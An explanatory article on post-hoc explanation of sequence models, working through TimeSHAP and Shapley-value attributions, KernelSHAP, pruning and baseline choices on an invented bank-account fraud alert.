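# Explaining model recommendations in high-stakes sequential decisions: TimeSHAP, decision-tree counterfactuals and the limits of post-hoc explanation

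## What has to be explained, and to whom

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of the demand for it comes from fields where experts make decisions with the help of a model. A fraud analyst reading an alert or a doctor reading a risk estimate may later have to defend their decision. The model often uses a history, such as the past payments on a card or the measurements from a hospital stay, which makes its output harder to explain than one based on a single snapshot. Two types of explanation are common. Attributions divide a model's score among the parts of its input, and counterfactual explanations describe a changed input that would have led to a different output.

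In an invented case, someone changes the password of a customer's online bank account. A login follows from a device new to the account, and three hours after the password change someone orders a transfer of 1,800 euros. The bank's fraud model scores the account 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the alert threshold of 0.50. An analyst must block the account or release it. A thief may have taken it over, or the customer may have bought a new phone. Whatever the analyst decides, the customer, an auditor or a court may later ask her why.

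The three events follow a real pattern. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, studied about 20 million logins, transactions and "enrollments" (changes to account settings, such as a new password) from bank accounts. The order enrollment, login, transaction is well known from stolen accounts, and one real account in the study reached a score of 0.84 after such a sequence. The paper introduced the TimeSHAP method, which computes attributions for models of this kind.

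### Score, recommendation and decision

The model produces only the score, 0.85. The recommendation to treat the account as stolen comes from comparing that score with 0.50, a threshold that people at the bank chose. The analyst decides whether to block or release.

A score of 0.85 means an 85 per cent chance of fraud only if the bank has checked that about 85 in every 100 accounts with such scores really were stolen. With a higher threshold, the bank gets fewer false alarms but misses more thefts. On test data, the model that Bento and colleagues studied caught 79.9 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flagged 0.89 per cent of the legitimate cases. Most of its alerts could still be false, because fraud is rare. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 100,000 transactions contain 100 frauds, and the model flags 80 of them along with about 890 legitimate transactions. Roughly eleven alerts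 in twelve are then false, so an analyst who followed every recommendation to block would usually be wrong.

Different methods explain different parts of this chain. TimeSHAP explains the score. Its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the real history and its score for an uninformative one. They don't depend on the threshold, so if the bank raised it to 0.90, the same history would cause no alert but the attributions would stay the same. A counterfactual explains the recommendation, since it describes a history for which the score would have fallen below the threshold of 0.50. Neither method explains the decision, for which the analyst may have used information the model didn't have, such as the customer's answer on the telephone.

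### Two meanings of "sequential"

Bento and colleagues call fraud detection a sequential decision-making task because the model's input is a sequence. The model takes one history and returns one score. The history might contain a password change, a login and a transfer, in that order, but none of these is a decision by the bank. The suitable tools for explaining a single recommendation based on a history are TimeSHAP, related methods, and counterfactuals that alter the input history, including those read from a decision tree.

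Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, call decisions sequential when each action changes the situation in which the next one is made. Their example is a doctor who has tried a series of treatments on a patient without success and wants to know which few choices, made differently, could have led to a better result. As an explanation, they look for an alternative series of actions that differs from the real one in at most *k* places.

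They contrast this with a bank loan, where the question may be how much lower an applicant's credit-card debt needed to be for their estimated chance of repayment to pass a threshold. Searching over possible inputs to the bank's model can answer that. Such a search can't answer the doctor's question, because a different treatment in the second week might have changed the patient's condition in the third, and the record holds only the condition that followed the treatment given. The doctor needs a causal model of how patients respond to treatment.

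The fraud case involves a sequence of decisions when the bank acts more than once. The analyst might hold the transfer, phone the customer and then release the account, and someone might later ask whether a full block at the start would have saved the money. Running an altered history through the fraud model cannot answer this, because it shows how the model's score would have changed but not what the thief would have done.

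### How a history becomes a score

A sequence model is any model whose output depends on an ordered history of events or measurements. The classic design is the recurrent neural network, whose central step Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, write in one line:

$$h_t = \sigma\left(W^{In} x_t + W^{Rec} h_{t-1} + b\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the event at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, which is a list of numbers. Training sets the weights $W^{In}$ and $W^{Rec}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. In the worked case, the network would turn the password change into a first hidden state, combine that state with the login to get a second, and combine the second with the transfer to get a third. A final layer would convert the third into 0.85. The third state would retain only a little information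 about the password change, mixed with information about the later events in numbers that have no labels.

Later recurrent designs add gates that control how much of the old state to keep. The fraud model in the TimeSHAP study uses one of these designs, the gated recurrent unit. Transformers are also sequence models, but they relate the steps to one another directly instead of passing a state from one step to the next.

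The input to such a model is a grid in which each column is an event and each row is a feature, a variable recorded at every step, such as the amount or the device. Each cell holds the value of one feature at one event, such as the 1,800 euros of the transfer. Explanation methods built for single inputs cover only the last column, so in the worked case they would divide the whole score among the properties of the transfer and attribute none of it to the password change. By TimeSHAP's estimates, this can be badly wrong. The latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the score on average in the flagged histories, but in the real account that scored 0.84 it contributed only 0.001, because the earlier events were already enough to reveal the theft.

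### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation method. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the input, and each case follows one path to an output. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that a shallow tree can serve several purposes: the whole tree shows the model's general logic, the path taken accounts for one output, and the other paths show what would have led to a different output. A standard tree needs a fixed list of inputs, so someone must first reduce the history to entries such as the hours since the last password change. The tree also has to stay small, and Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes.

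A recurrent network is not as readable, so its users turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the model's output after training, without changing the model. (*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) instead uses the term for an explanation that comes after the event it explains.) One post-hoc method is the surrogate tree, a decision tree trained to imitate the outputs of the more complicated model. Because the reader follows the tree instead of the model, the tree's value as an explanation depends on how often their outputs agree.

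An attribution gives each part of the input a number for its share of the score. TimeSHAP uses Shapley values, which average what a part adds to the score over every order of adding the parts. "Adding" a part means switching it from a baseline, a stand-in value such as the training-data average, to its real value. The number is negative when a part lowers the score, as account-security features tended to do in the TimeSHAP study.

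A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. For the invented account, the explanation might be that the score would have stayed under 0.50 if the login had come from a familiar device. Running the altered history through the model would test whether that is true.

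Vidal and Ferry (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that post-hoc explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

### The questions an expert may face

Liao and Varshney describe a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems, drawn from interviews with 20 designers and sorted into nine categories. Some categories concern a single output: why the system produced it, why it did not produce a different one, what would change it and what would leave it the same. Others concern the system's general logic, performance and training data.

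*Questioning the AI* (2020) reports that the wish to understand a particular decision often ranked at the top, and that it usually followed a surprise. People who ask "why" after a surprise tend to mean "why this, and not what I expected?", and a list of influential inputs does not answer that question. One informant complained that a popular attribution method could identify a garment's boot cut as the reason for its poor sales forecast, but could not show whether a skinny cut would have done any better.

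For the analyst with the blocked or released account, the questions come down to four.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the model respond to? | An attribution over events, features and cells, with checks that it reflects how the model behaves |
| What would have changed its output? | A counterfactual history, run through the model to confirm the new score |
| Was the output correct? | Facts from outside the model: the customer's account of events, the eventual outcome, the model's error record on similar alerts |
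| Why did you follow it, or override it? | What the analyst knew and checked at the time, her reasons, and the bank's policy for such alerts |

Anyone with access to the model can gather evidence about its responses months later, if the bank has kept the history and the exact version of the model. That evidence doesn't establish whether the model was correct. The model may have responded to exactly the events an experienced analyst would have picked out and still have been wrong, because the customer really had bought a new phone.

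Why the analyst followed the recommendation is a question about a person, so it does not fit well into any of the nine categories, which are all about the AI. People disagree about how far an explanation of the model can help justify her decision. But if she did not see the explanation before she decided, it cannot have been one of her reasons, however accurate it is.

### Who is asking

Leue and colleagues define an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. By that definition, an attribution that helps one reader may not be an explanation for another.

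The analyst has one case to review and little time. She needs to know whether to trust this alert and what to check next. If the attribution falls mainly on the password change, she can call the customer on a number that was on file before the change and ask whether he made it. She also needs a general understanding of the model, but at a different time. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who wants an overview when first introduced to a system and the reasoning about a particular patient when treating them.

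Developers look for faults across many cases. When Bento and colleagues combined their attributions over all the flagged histories, they found signs of two problems that a single alert would not have revealed. The client's age stood out, and a later audit found that the model had a different false alarm rate for older clients. Two other features never contributed anything, and these turned out to have the same value in every history.

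An auditor reviews the process later to judge whether it was sound. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) lists traceable documentation and accountability logs among the needs of regulators and compliance officers, and describes internal auditors as comparing automated systems with traditional human logic. In the worked case, an auditor might ask who set the threshold at 0.50, which error figures they used, and how often analysts override the model, questions that an attribution for one account does not help answer.

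The customer is the hardest audience to serve. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest counterfactuals for laypeople, which makes sense for a refused loan because the applicant can pay off some debt and apply again. A customer whose account the bank has blocked cannot go back and log in from his old phone. Worse, a precise account of what would have kept the score under 0.50 would also help the next thief avoid a block, and Bento and colleagues disguised the names of their model's features for security reasons. An honest customer mostly needs his account back, a plain statement of what prompted the block, and a way to contest it. If the analyst had released the account and a thief had taken the money, the same customer would want to know why the account was released despite a score of 0.85.

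## Computing TimeSHAP attributions step by step

TimeSHAP estimates what each part of a history adds to the score by running the model many times on altered copies of that history. In each copy, some parts keep their real values and the rest take baseline values. The parts that keep their real values form a coalition, a term from game theory. The worked case has three events, the password change (P), the login from a new device (L) and the transfer (T), and each can be real or baseline, which makes eight coalitions. Suppose the bank's model gives them these scores:

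| Events kept real | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| P | 0.15 |
| L | 0.05 |
| T | 0.25 |
| P+L | 0.20 |
| P+T | 0.75 |
| L+T | 0.25 |
| P+L+T | 0.85 |

A sequence of three baseline events scores 0.05 and the real history scores 0.85, so TimeSHAP divides the difference of 0.80 among the events. Neither the password change nor the transfer comes near the alert threshold of 0.50 alone, but together they easily exceed it. The login affects the score only when the password change is also present.

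### The Shapley value of each event

The amount the password change adds depends on which events are already in the history. It adds 0.10 if the login and the transfer are still at baseline, and 0.60 if both are already there. A Shapley value averages these amounts over every order in which the events could be added.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In TimeSHAP, the players are events, and an event's worth is the amount by which it raises the score.

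Three events can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | P adds | L adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, L, T | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| P, T, L | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| L, P, T | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| L, T, P | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| T, P, L | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| T, L, P | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.342 | 0.042 | 0.417 |

Every row adds up to 0.80, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

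$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all parts and $M$ is their number. $S$ runs over every coalition that leaves out part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the parts in $S$ are real. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three events it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For the three events of the case:

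$$\phi_P=\tfrac13(0.10)+\tfrac16(0.15)+\tfrac16(0.50)+\tfrac13(0.60)=0.342$$

$$\phi_L=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(0.05)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac13(0.10)=0.042$$

$$\phi_T=\tfrac13(0.20)+\tfrac16(0.60)+\tfrac16(0.20)+\tfrac13(0.65)=0.417$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, justify using this average to divide up the 0.80 with three properties that attributions should have. The attributions and the starting value should add up to the model's score. A part missing from the input should get zero. If the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before to every coalition, that part's attribution should not fall. Among explanations that give each part one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three properties.

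The proof assumes a fixed baseline, meaning the input that replaces an absent part. A different baseline would change most of the eight scores and therefore the attributions, which would still be the unique Shapley values for that baseline. So the theorem doesn't show that 0.342 is the only correct figure for the password change.

### What the averages hide

The password change adds only 0.10 by itself, yet its attribution is 0.342. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a way to trace the difference that goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi. Each combination of events has a "dividend", the part of its effect that its smaller combinations don't already account for. The password change and the transfer together raise the score by 0.70 above the empty history. Separately they raise it by 0.10 and 0.20, so the pair's dividend is 0.40. Each combination's dividend is split equally among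 its events, and an event's Shapley value is the sum of its shares.

| Combination | Dividend | Share for each member |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| T | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P+L | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| P+T | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| P+L+T | 0.05 | 0.017 |

The login alone and the pair L+T have dividends of zero. The password change gets 0.10 on its own, 0.20 from its combination with the transfer, 0.025 from its combination with the login and 0.017 from all three together. More than half of its 0.342 total comes from the pair P+T.

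An analyst who has only the three attributions can't recover any of this. With the login and the transfer real and the password change at baseline, the model's actual score is 0.25. If she instead subtracted the password change's attribution of 0.342 from the original score of 0.85, she would get 0.508, just above the alert threshold, and wrongly conclude that the model would have raised the alert without the password change. Subtraction gives the wrong answer because the transfer's attribution includes half of the joint effect of P and T, which also disappears when the password change is removed. Attributions divide up a score the model has already given, so finding its score for a different history requires running it on that history.

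### KernelSHAP: the same values from a regression

Running the model eight times is easy, but each additional event doubles the number of coalitions, and a history of 138 events has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ of them. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that the exact calculation requires each player's contribution to every possible subset, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of players.

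TimeSHAP builds on a shortcut called KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper. They turned the calculation into a weighted regression. It looks for a starting value $\phi_0$ and one number $\phi_i$ per part such that adding up the numbers of the parts in a coalition comes as close as possible to the model's score for that coalition:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{0<|S|<M} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

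The weight $\pi(S)$ would be infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) handles them with hard constraints. $\phi_0$ must equal the score of the empty coalition, and $\phi_0$ plus all the attributions must equal the score of the full one. In the case, these constraints fix $\phi_0$ at 0.05 and the sum of the attributions at 0.80.

With three events, each of the six coalitions between the empty and full ones has a weight of 1/3, so the fit is ordinary least squares and can be done by hand. The password change alone adds 0.10, which gives one estimate of $\phi_P$. The coalition L+T, which leaves it out, falls 0.60 short of the full score. Since the attributions must add up to 0.80, this gives a second estimate of 0.60. The least-squares fit to these two estimates is their mean, 0.35. In the same way, the login gets 0.05, the mean of 0 and 0.10,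 and the transfer gets 0.425, the mean of 0.20 and 0.65. These three values add up to 0.825. Subtracting a third of the 0.025 excess from each gives 0.342, 0.042 and 0.417, exactly the values obtained by averaging over the six orders.

The weights matter more in longer histories. With 14 events, a coalition that keeps a single event has 924 times the weight of one that keeps seven. Coalitions that contain almost none or almost all of the parts get the most weight because they come closest to isolating the effect of one part. An earlier method, LIME, also fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, but its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's attributions can therefore fail to add up to the score, or break the rule about changed models.

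The regression has the advantage of also working with a sample of the coalitions. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for Shapley values, describes the usual procedure of drawing coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and always including the empty and full coalitions. Each score in the sample helps estimate all the attributions at once, which *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) gives as one reason the method is efficient. The same paper cites proofs that the estimates approach the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. With a limited sample, two runs on the same alert can give different attributions even if the model and the account have not changed.

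### Why the latest event is not enough

Lundberg and Lee designed KernelSHAP for models that take one set of inputs and return one output, whereas a recurrent network also relies on its hidden state. Someone could apply KernelSHAP to only the latest event and leave the hidden state unchanged. In the worked case, the empty coalition would then be the real password change and login followed by a baseline event, which scores 0.20. The full coalition would still score 0.85, and the method would divide the 0.65 difference among the transfer's features, including its amount and device.

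Part of the password change's effect would then be in the starting value of 0.20, which most readers would take for the model's neutral score. The rest would be in the numbers for the transfer. After two baseline events, a transfer adds only 0.20 to the score, but here it adds 0.65 because of the password change. An analyst with this explanation might conclude that 1,800 euros was a suspicious amount and call the customer about it, when the order of events had raised the score.

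One could also treat the hidden state as an extra input and switch it between its real value and the value it would have after baseline events. The past as a whole would then get 0.375 and the transfer 0.425. This is better, since nearly half of the 0.80 now goes to events before the transfer. But it doesn't show how the 0.375 divides between the password change and the login, and neither do the numbers inside the hidden state, because they are unlabelled.

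Bento and colleagues therefore treat the whole history as the input and leave the hidden state out of the explanation. Each time TimeSHAP alters the history, the network processes it again from the beginning and builds a new hidden state. The attribution for the password change then includes any effect the change had on the score through the network's memory. The method needs access only to the network's scores, not its weights.

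### Switching rows and columns

TimeSHAP writes the grid of features (rows) and events (columns) as a matrix $X$. A second matrix of the same size, $B$, holds the baseline. All columns of $B$ are the same, because one average event stands in at every step. With only two features, the matrices for the case would be:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}x_{1P}&x_{1L}&x_{1T}\\x_{2P}&x_{2L}&x_{2T}\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}b_1&b_1&b_1\\b_2&b_2&b_2\end{pmatrix}$$

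To switch off an event, TimeSHAP replaces its column in $X$ with the same column of $B$. To switch off a feature, it replaces a row. The matrix on the left below keeps the password change and the transfer but not the login. The one on the right keeps the first feature but not the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{1P}&b_1&x_{1T}\\x_{2P}&b_2&x_{2T}\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}x_{1P}&x_{1L}&x_{1T}\\b_2&b_2&b_2\end{pmatrix}$$

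In general, let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros with an entry for each part, and let $D_z$ be the matrix with $z$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The altered history is $XD_z + B(I-D_z)$ when the parts are events, and $D_zX + (I-D_z)B$ when they are features. In the left-hand example, $z$ is (1, 0, 1). The model's score for the altered matrix is $v(S)$, and the remaining steps are the same as in KernelSHAP.

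TimeSHAP replaces the login with an average event rather than deleting it, so the network still processes three events. The 0.75 for P+T is therefore the score for a history with an average event between the password change and the transfer.

Both formulas give $B$ when every part is off and $X$ when every part is on, so the feature attributions for the invented account add up to the same 0.80 as the event attributions. The two sets divide the same amount in different ways, so adding them together would be a mistake. Each feature attribution covers the whole history, so the number for "device" gives the effect of the device values at all three events together, without showing which of them mattered.

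Lundberg and Lee account for absent inputs by taking the model's expected score given the inputs that are present. They simplify this to replacing absent inputs with their averages by assuming that the inputs are independent of one another and that the model is linear. Neither assumption really holds for a recurrent fraud model, because a login from a new device is probably more common after a password change than at other times, and a recurrent network isn't linear. The reason to use averages anyway is that each coalition then needs only one run of the model. The user has to check how much the choice of baseline matters.

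### Pruning old events

A real account may have hundreds of events before the suspicious ones. Most of them hardly affect the current score, but each one doubles the number of coalitions. TimeSHAP therefore begins with a pruning step, which looks for a point in the history before which events have little effect on the score.

The step splits the history into an older and a recent block and treats each block as a single part. With two parts there are only four coalitions, and the exact Shapley value of the older block takes one line:

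$$\phi_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\Bigl\{\bigl[v(\text{old})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\bigl[v(\text{all})-v(\text{recent})\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

At first the recent block contains only the latest event. If the older block's value is above a tolerance the user has chosen, the boundary moves back by one event and the test runs again. The search stops as soon as the value falls below the tolerance. The older events then stay in the explanation as one block with one attribution, and each recent event gets its own.

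In the worked case, the search begins with P+L as the older block and T as the recent one. The value of the older block is half of 0.15 plus 0.60, which is 0.375. Next it tests P against L+T:

$$\phi_{P}=\tfrac12\bigl\{[0.15-0.05]+[0.85-0.25]\bigr\}=0.35$$

Both results are far above a tolerance of 0.025, so TimeSHAP keeps all three events. The value of 0.35 differs slightly from the 0.342 of the full calculation because the test treats the login and the transfer as a single part, but the difference doesn't affect the decision to keep the password change. If the customer had logged in to check his balance 200 times before the password change, the search would take one more step and test those 200 logins against the three suspicious events. Their value would probably be close to zero, so TimeSHAP would group them together.

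The search takes little compute. The scores of the empty and full histories stay the same throughout, so each step needs two new model runs, and even a history of 138 events needs fewer than 300. However, the search can miss influential events because it tests only the total for the older block, and contributions with opposite signs can cancel out. If one old event raised the score by 0.20 and another lowered it by the same amount, the block's total would be near zero and both events would disappear from the explanation.

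### Attributions for single cells

An analyst may want to know both which feature mattered and when, for instance whether it was the device at the login or at the transfer. This requires attributions for single cells, each of which is one feature at one event. Three events with ten features each already give 30 cells and more than a billion coalitions.

TimeSHAP keeps this manageable by using the event and feature attributions it has already computed. It treats a cell as a separate part only where an important event meets an important feature, and it combines the remaining cells into groups that are switched on and off together. In the worked case, someone might select two events, the password change and the transfer, and two features. That leaves four single cells and several groups, and with ten parts in total there would be 1,024 coalitions. Each group gets only a joint attribution, so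 if a feature that otherwise doesn't matter has one unusual value, the cell explanation may never show that value separately.

### The study of stolen accounts

Bento and colleagues developed TimeSHAP for fraud detection, tested it on the bank data and gated recurrent unit described earlier, and presented the results at KDD 2021, a data mining conference. They allowed 32,000 sampled coalitions for each explanation. A history of 14 parts has 16,384 coalitions, which is within that limit, but a history of 15 parts has 32,768. TimeSHAP could therefore calculate the event attributions exactly for histories of up to 14 parts and had to estimate them for longer ones.

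| | Without pruning | Pruned at a tolerance of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of events | 138.5 | 14 |
| Share of histories short enough for exact calculation | 10% | 58.3% |
| Relative standard deviation over ten runs | 1.71 | 0.98 |

Pruning cut the typical flagged history from 138 events to 14, which reduces the computation and gives the analyst fewer events to review. It also showed that the model's scores for flagged accounts depended mostly on recent events.

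The last row is less reassuring because its relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.98, so the attributions typically varied from run to run by about as much as their own size. Suppose a login on another account has an average attribution of 0.10 over many runs. A single run might well return 0.02 or 0.18, so one run could put the login at the top of the list and the next could put it near the bottom. An analyst normally sees one run, so if she records that the login contributed 0.18, that figure may reflect the sample of coalitions as much as the model.

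The average probably overstates the problem for the events that matter most. Most events in a long history have attributions close to zero, where a tiny absolute change is a large relative one. The attribution of a dominant event is likely to vary less. When TimeSHAP can evaluate every coalition, as it can with the three events of the worked case, there is no sampling noise. An analyst who means to rely on an attribution should therefore check whether it is exact or estimated and, if it is estimated, how much it varies between runs.

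### What the attributions revealed about the model

In the invented account, 52 per cent of the 0.80 is attributed to the transfer, not far from the latest event's average share of 41 per cent in the study. That share varies widely between accounts. Bento and colleagues also examined two individual flagged histories, A and B. History B is the account already described, whose current event contributed almost nothing to its score of 0.84. The invented case would look similar if the thief had logged in once more after making the transfer. The model would score the account again at the new login and raise an alert, even though the login itself could be ordinary. An analyst who inspected only that login would then find nothing wrong and might release the account. With the event attributions, she would go back to the password change and the transfer.

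The high feature attribution for the client's age showed that the model's scores depended on age, but not that the model treated anyone unfairly. Age would be informative if thieves targeted older clients more often. Only a comparison of false alarm rates, which the later audit provided, could show whether older clients fared differently.

Bento and colleagues report that the events and features TimeSHAP identified as important matched what fraud analysts regard as signs of a stolen account. This is some evidence that the model had learned sensible patterns. It is weaker evidence that TimeSHAP explains the model accurately, because experts tend to find an explanation convincing when it names the signs they already look for, whether or not the model used them. The study also did not include a controlled test in which some analysts decided with the explanations and others without, so it does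 not show whether TimeSHAP helps anyone to block more thieves or release more legitimate customers. Trials with fraud analysts have since examined this question for other explanation methods.

### The software today

The fraud-detection company Feedzai publishes the method as an open-source Python package, timeshap. The user supplies the model, the history to explain and a baseline event. According to the package documentation from Bento and colleagues, the model must be a function that takes an array indexed by sequence, event and feature, and returns one score per sequence. Any such model works, including a transformer.

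The documentation strongly recommends that a recurrent model also return its hidden state, because this makes the calculation much more efficient. After pruning, the block of old events is either entirely real or entirely baseline, so it can lead to only two hidden states. Once both are stored, the network needs to process only the recent events for each coalition. If the invented customer had those 200 earlier logins, each run would take three steps instead of 203.

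The package has separate functions for pruning and for event, feature and cell attributions. Other functions repeat the pruning and the event and feature attributions over many histories and combine the results. A developer would use these to look for something like the age effect. The user chooses the tolerance and the number of sampled coalitions.

For a long time, nobody seemed to be maintaining Bento and colleagues' TimeSHAP package. A spring 2025 copy of its repository record at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives December 2023 as the date of the last change and lists 12 open issues. Version 1.0.5 came out on 20 November 2026 with support for Python 3.10 to 3.14. It made up only 23 per cent of downloads in the latest quarter, partly because it was so new, while version 1.0.4 made up 64 per cent. A bank that stores an attribution with an alert should also store the package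 version, baseline, tolerance, number of coalitions and random seed. Otherwise, an auditor who later repeats the calculation and gets a different number will not be able to tell whether the software, the settings or the sampling caused the difference.

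## Choosing settings and checking that an attribution can be trusted

Two banks could run TimeSHAP on the same model and account and report different attributions, because the method leaves several choices to its user. The choice of baseline often matters most. In the worked case the baseline was an average event, so each attribution measured what a real event added compared with an average one. The bank could reasonably have chosen a different baseline.

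### Choosing a baseline

Suppose absent events take their values from a real, legitimate customer who logged in twice from a familiar device and then transferred 1,500 euros. The model might then score the eight coalitions of the password change (P), the login (L) and the transfer (T) like this:

| Events kept real | Score, average events as baseline | Score, reference customer as baseline |
|---|---|---|
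| none | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| P | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| L | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| T | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| P+L | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| P+T | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| L+T | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| P+L+T | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With the reference customer, the password change alone brings the score to 0.65, because an ordinary transfer still follows it. The Shapley formula gives these attributions:

| Event | Average events | Reference customer |
|---|---|---|
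| Password change | 0.342 | 0.625 |
| Login | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Transfer | 0.417 | 0.075 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The transfer's attribution drops from the largest to a tenth of the total. Both columns are exact Shapley values for the same model and account, but they are based on different comparisons. The reference customer also sent a large sum, so the transfer does little to explain why this account scored higher than his. An analyst might phone the customer about the amount after seeing only the left-hand column, but would ask about the password after seeing only the right-hand one.

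Some software uses zeros instead. If the bank has rescaled its features so that each has a mean of zero, this is the same as using averages. Otherwise zero can be a poor stand-in for "nothing unusual". For example, zero hours since the last password change is about the most suspicious value that feature can take. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared zeros with averages on five datasets of gestures, eye movements, exercises and starlight. The two usually did about equally well, and averages did better in a few cases.

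A baseline can also hide a feature the model relies on. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecasting model with a holiday feature. If the baseline day is an ordinary working day, that feature gets an attribution of zero on every working day because its value matches the baseline. Similarly, a fraud model might lower its score for logins from familiar devices, but if the baseline also has a familiar device, the attributions for those logins won't show this effect.

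### Histories that never occur

An average event might be 70 per cent login, 25 per cent transaction and 5 per cent enrollment, on a device that is one-tenth new. No real event looks like this, but seven of the eight histories behind the original attributions contain at least one such event. Nothing in the model's training ensures that it scores these histories sensibly, and a strange score for any of them changes the attributions.

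Drawing real values for each feature separately can still produce unrealistic inputs. Hertel and colleagues give the examples of a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon, and 30°C in winter. At the bank, it could produce a password change with a transfer amount attached.

*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces a missing stretch of a continuous signal with a straight line between the values at its two ends, which avoids the sudden jumps that zeros and averages create. That could work for a heart trace, but not for separate events such as a password change and a transfer, which have no intermediate values.

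*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) generates the replacement from data. It divides a heartbeat into the regions a cardiologist would name, and when a region is absent, a statistical model draws a plausible new shape for it. By default the new shape follows the pattern of normal heartbeats, so an attribution shows the effect of this patient's departure from normal. Patient details such as age and sex get attributions on the same scale as the regions. In one test, on a model that detects thickening of the heart muscle, age was the most influential input for 62.5 per cent of 40 heartbeats. The method depends on a good generator, however, and Menadjiev and colleagues found that their generator's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate.

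Realistic replacements can also produce positive attributions for inputs the model never uses. Suppose thieves nearly always change the phone number and the password together, and the fraud model uses only the password change. If the explanation method keeps the new phone number and a generator fills in the rest of the history to match, the generator will usually add a password change, which raises the score. The phone number then gets a positive attribution even though the model doesn't use it. Researchers describe such attributions as true to the data but not to the model. Replacements that don't depend on the kept values are better for explaining what the model responded to, although some of the resulting histories will be unrealistic.

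Hertel and colleagues avoid replacement values with SHAPformer, a transformer trained to work with missing inputs. In each training example, every group of inputs has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden, so the model learns to forecast from any subset. On German electricity data its typical error was 265.9 megawatts, against 263.1 for an ordinary transformer. An explanation took 0.60 seconds, compared with 484 for a standard sampling method. Most of that speedup came from gathering 2,184 inputs into 13 groups, since a sampling method that used the same groups took 3.54 seconds. A bank using this approach would have to train a new fraud model, and the explanations would describe that model, not the one that raised earlier alerts.

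### How finely to divide a history

TimeSHAP can give each event its own attribution, but in long signals a single measurement often means little. WindowSHAP (Nayebi et al., 2023) gives one attribution to each stretch of consecutive steps. This reduces the number of coalitions, but someone has to decide where each stretch begins and ends.

Papadeas and colleagues tested eight algorithms for dividing a signal into segments, using four types of classifier. Cutting the signal into equal lengths did as well as or better than most of the more elaborate algorithms and took almost no computation. They conclude that the number of segments matters more than how they are chosen. Published comparisons mostly vary the algorithm, so the evidence that the algorithm seldom matters is stronger than the evidence that the number of segments does.

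They also found that dividing each segment's attribution by its length improves explanations when segments have unequal lengths. Suppose a 50-step segment has an attribution of 0.30 and a 5-step segment has 0.20. If every step takes the value of its segment, all 50 steps in the long segment outrank the 5 in the short one. Dividing by length gives 0.006 per step in the long segment and 0.04 in the short one, and the step values again add up to each segment's attribution.

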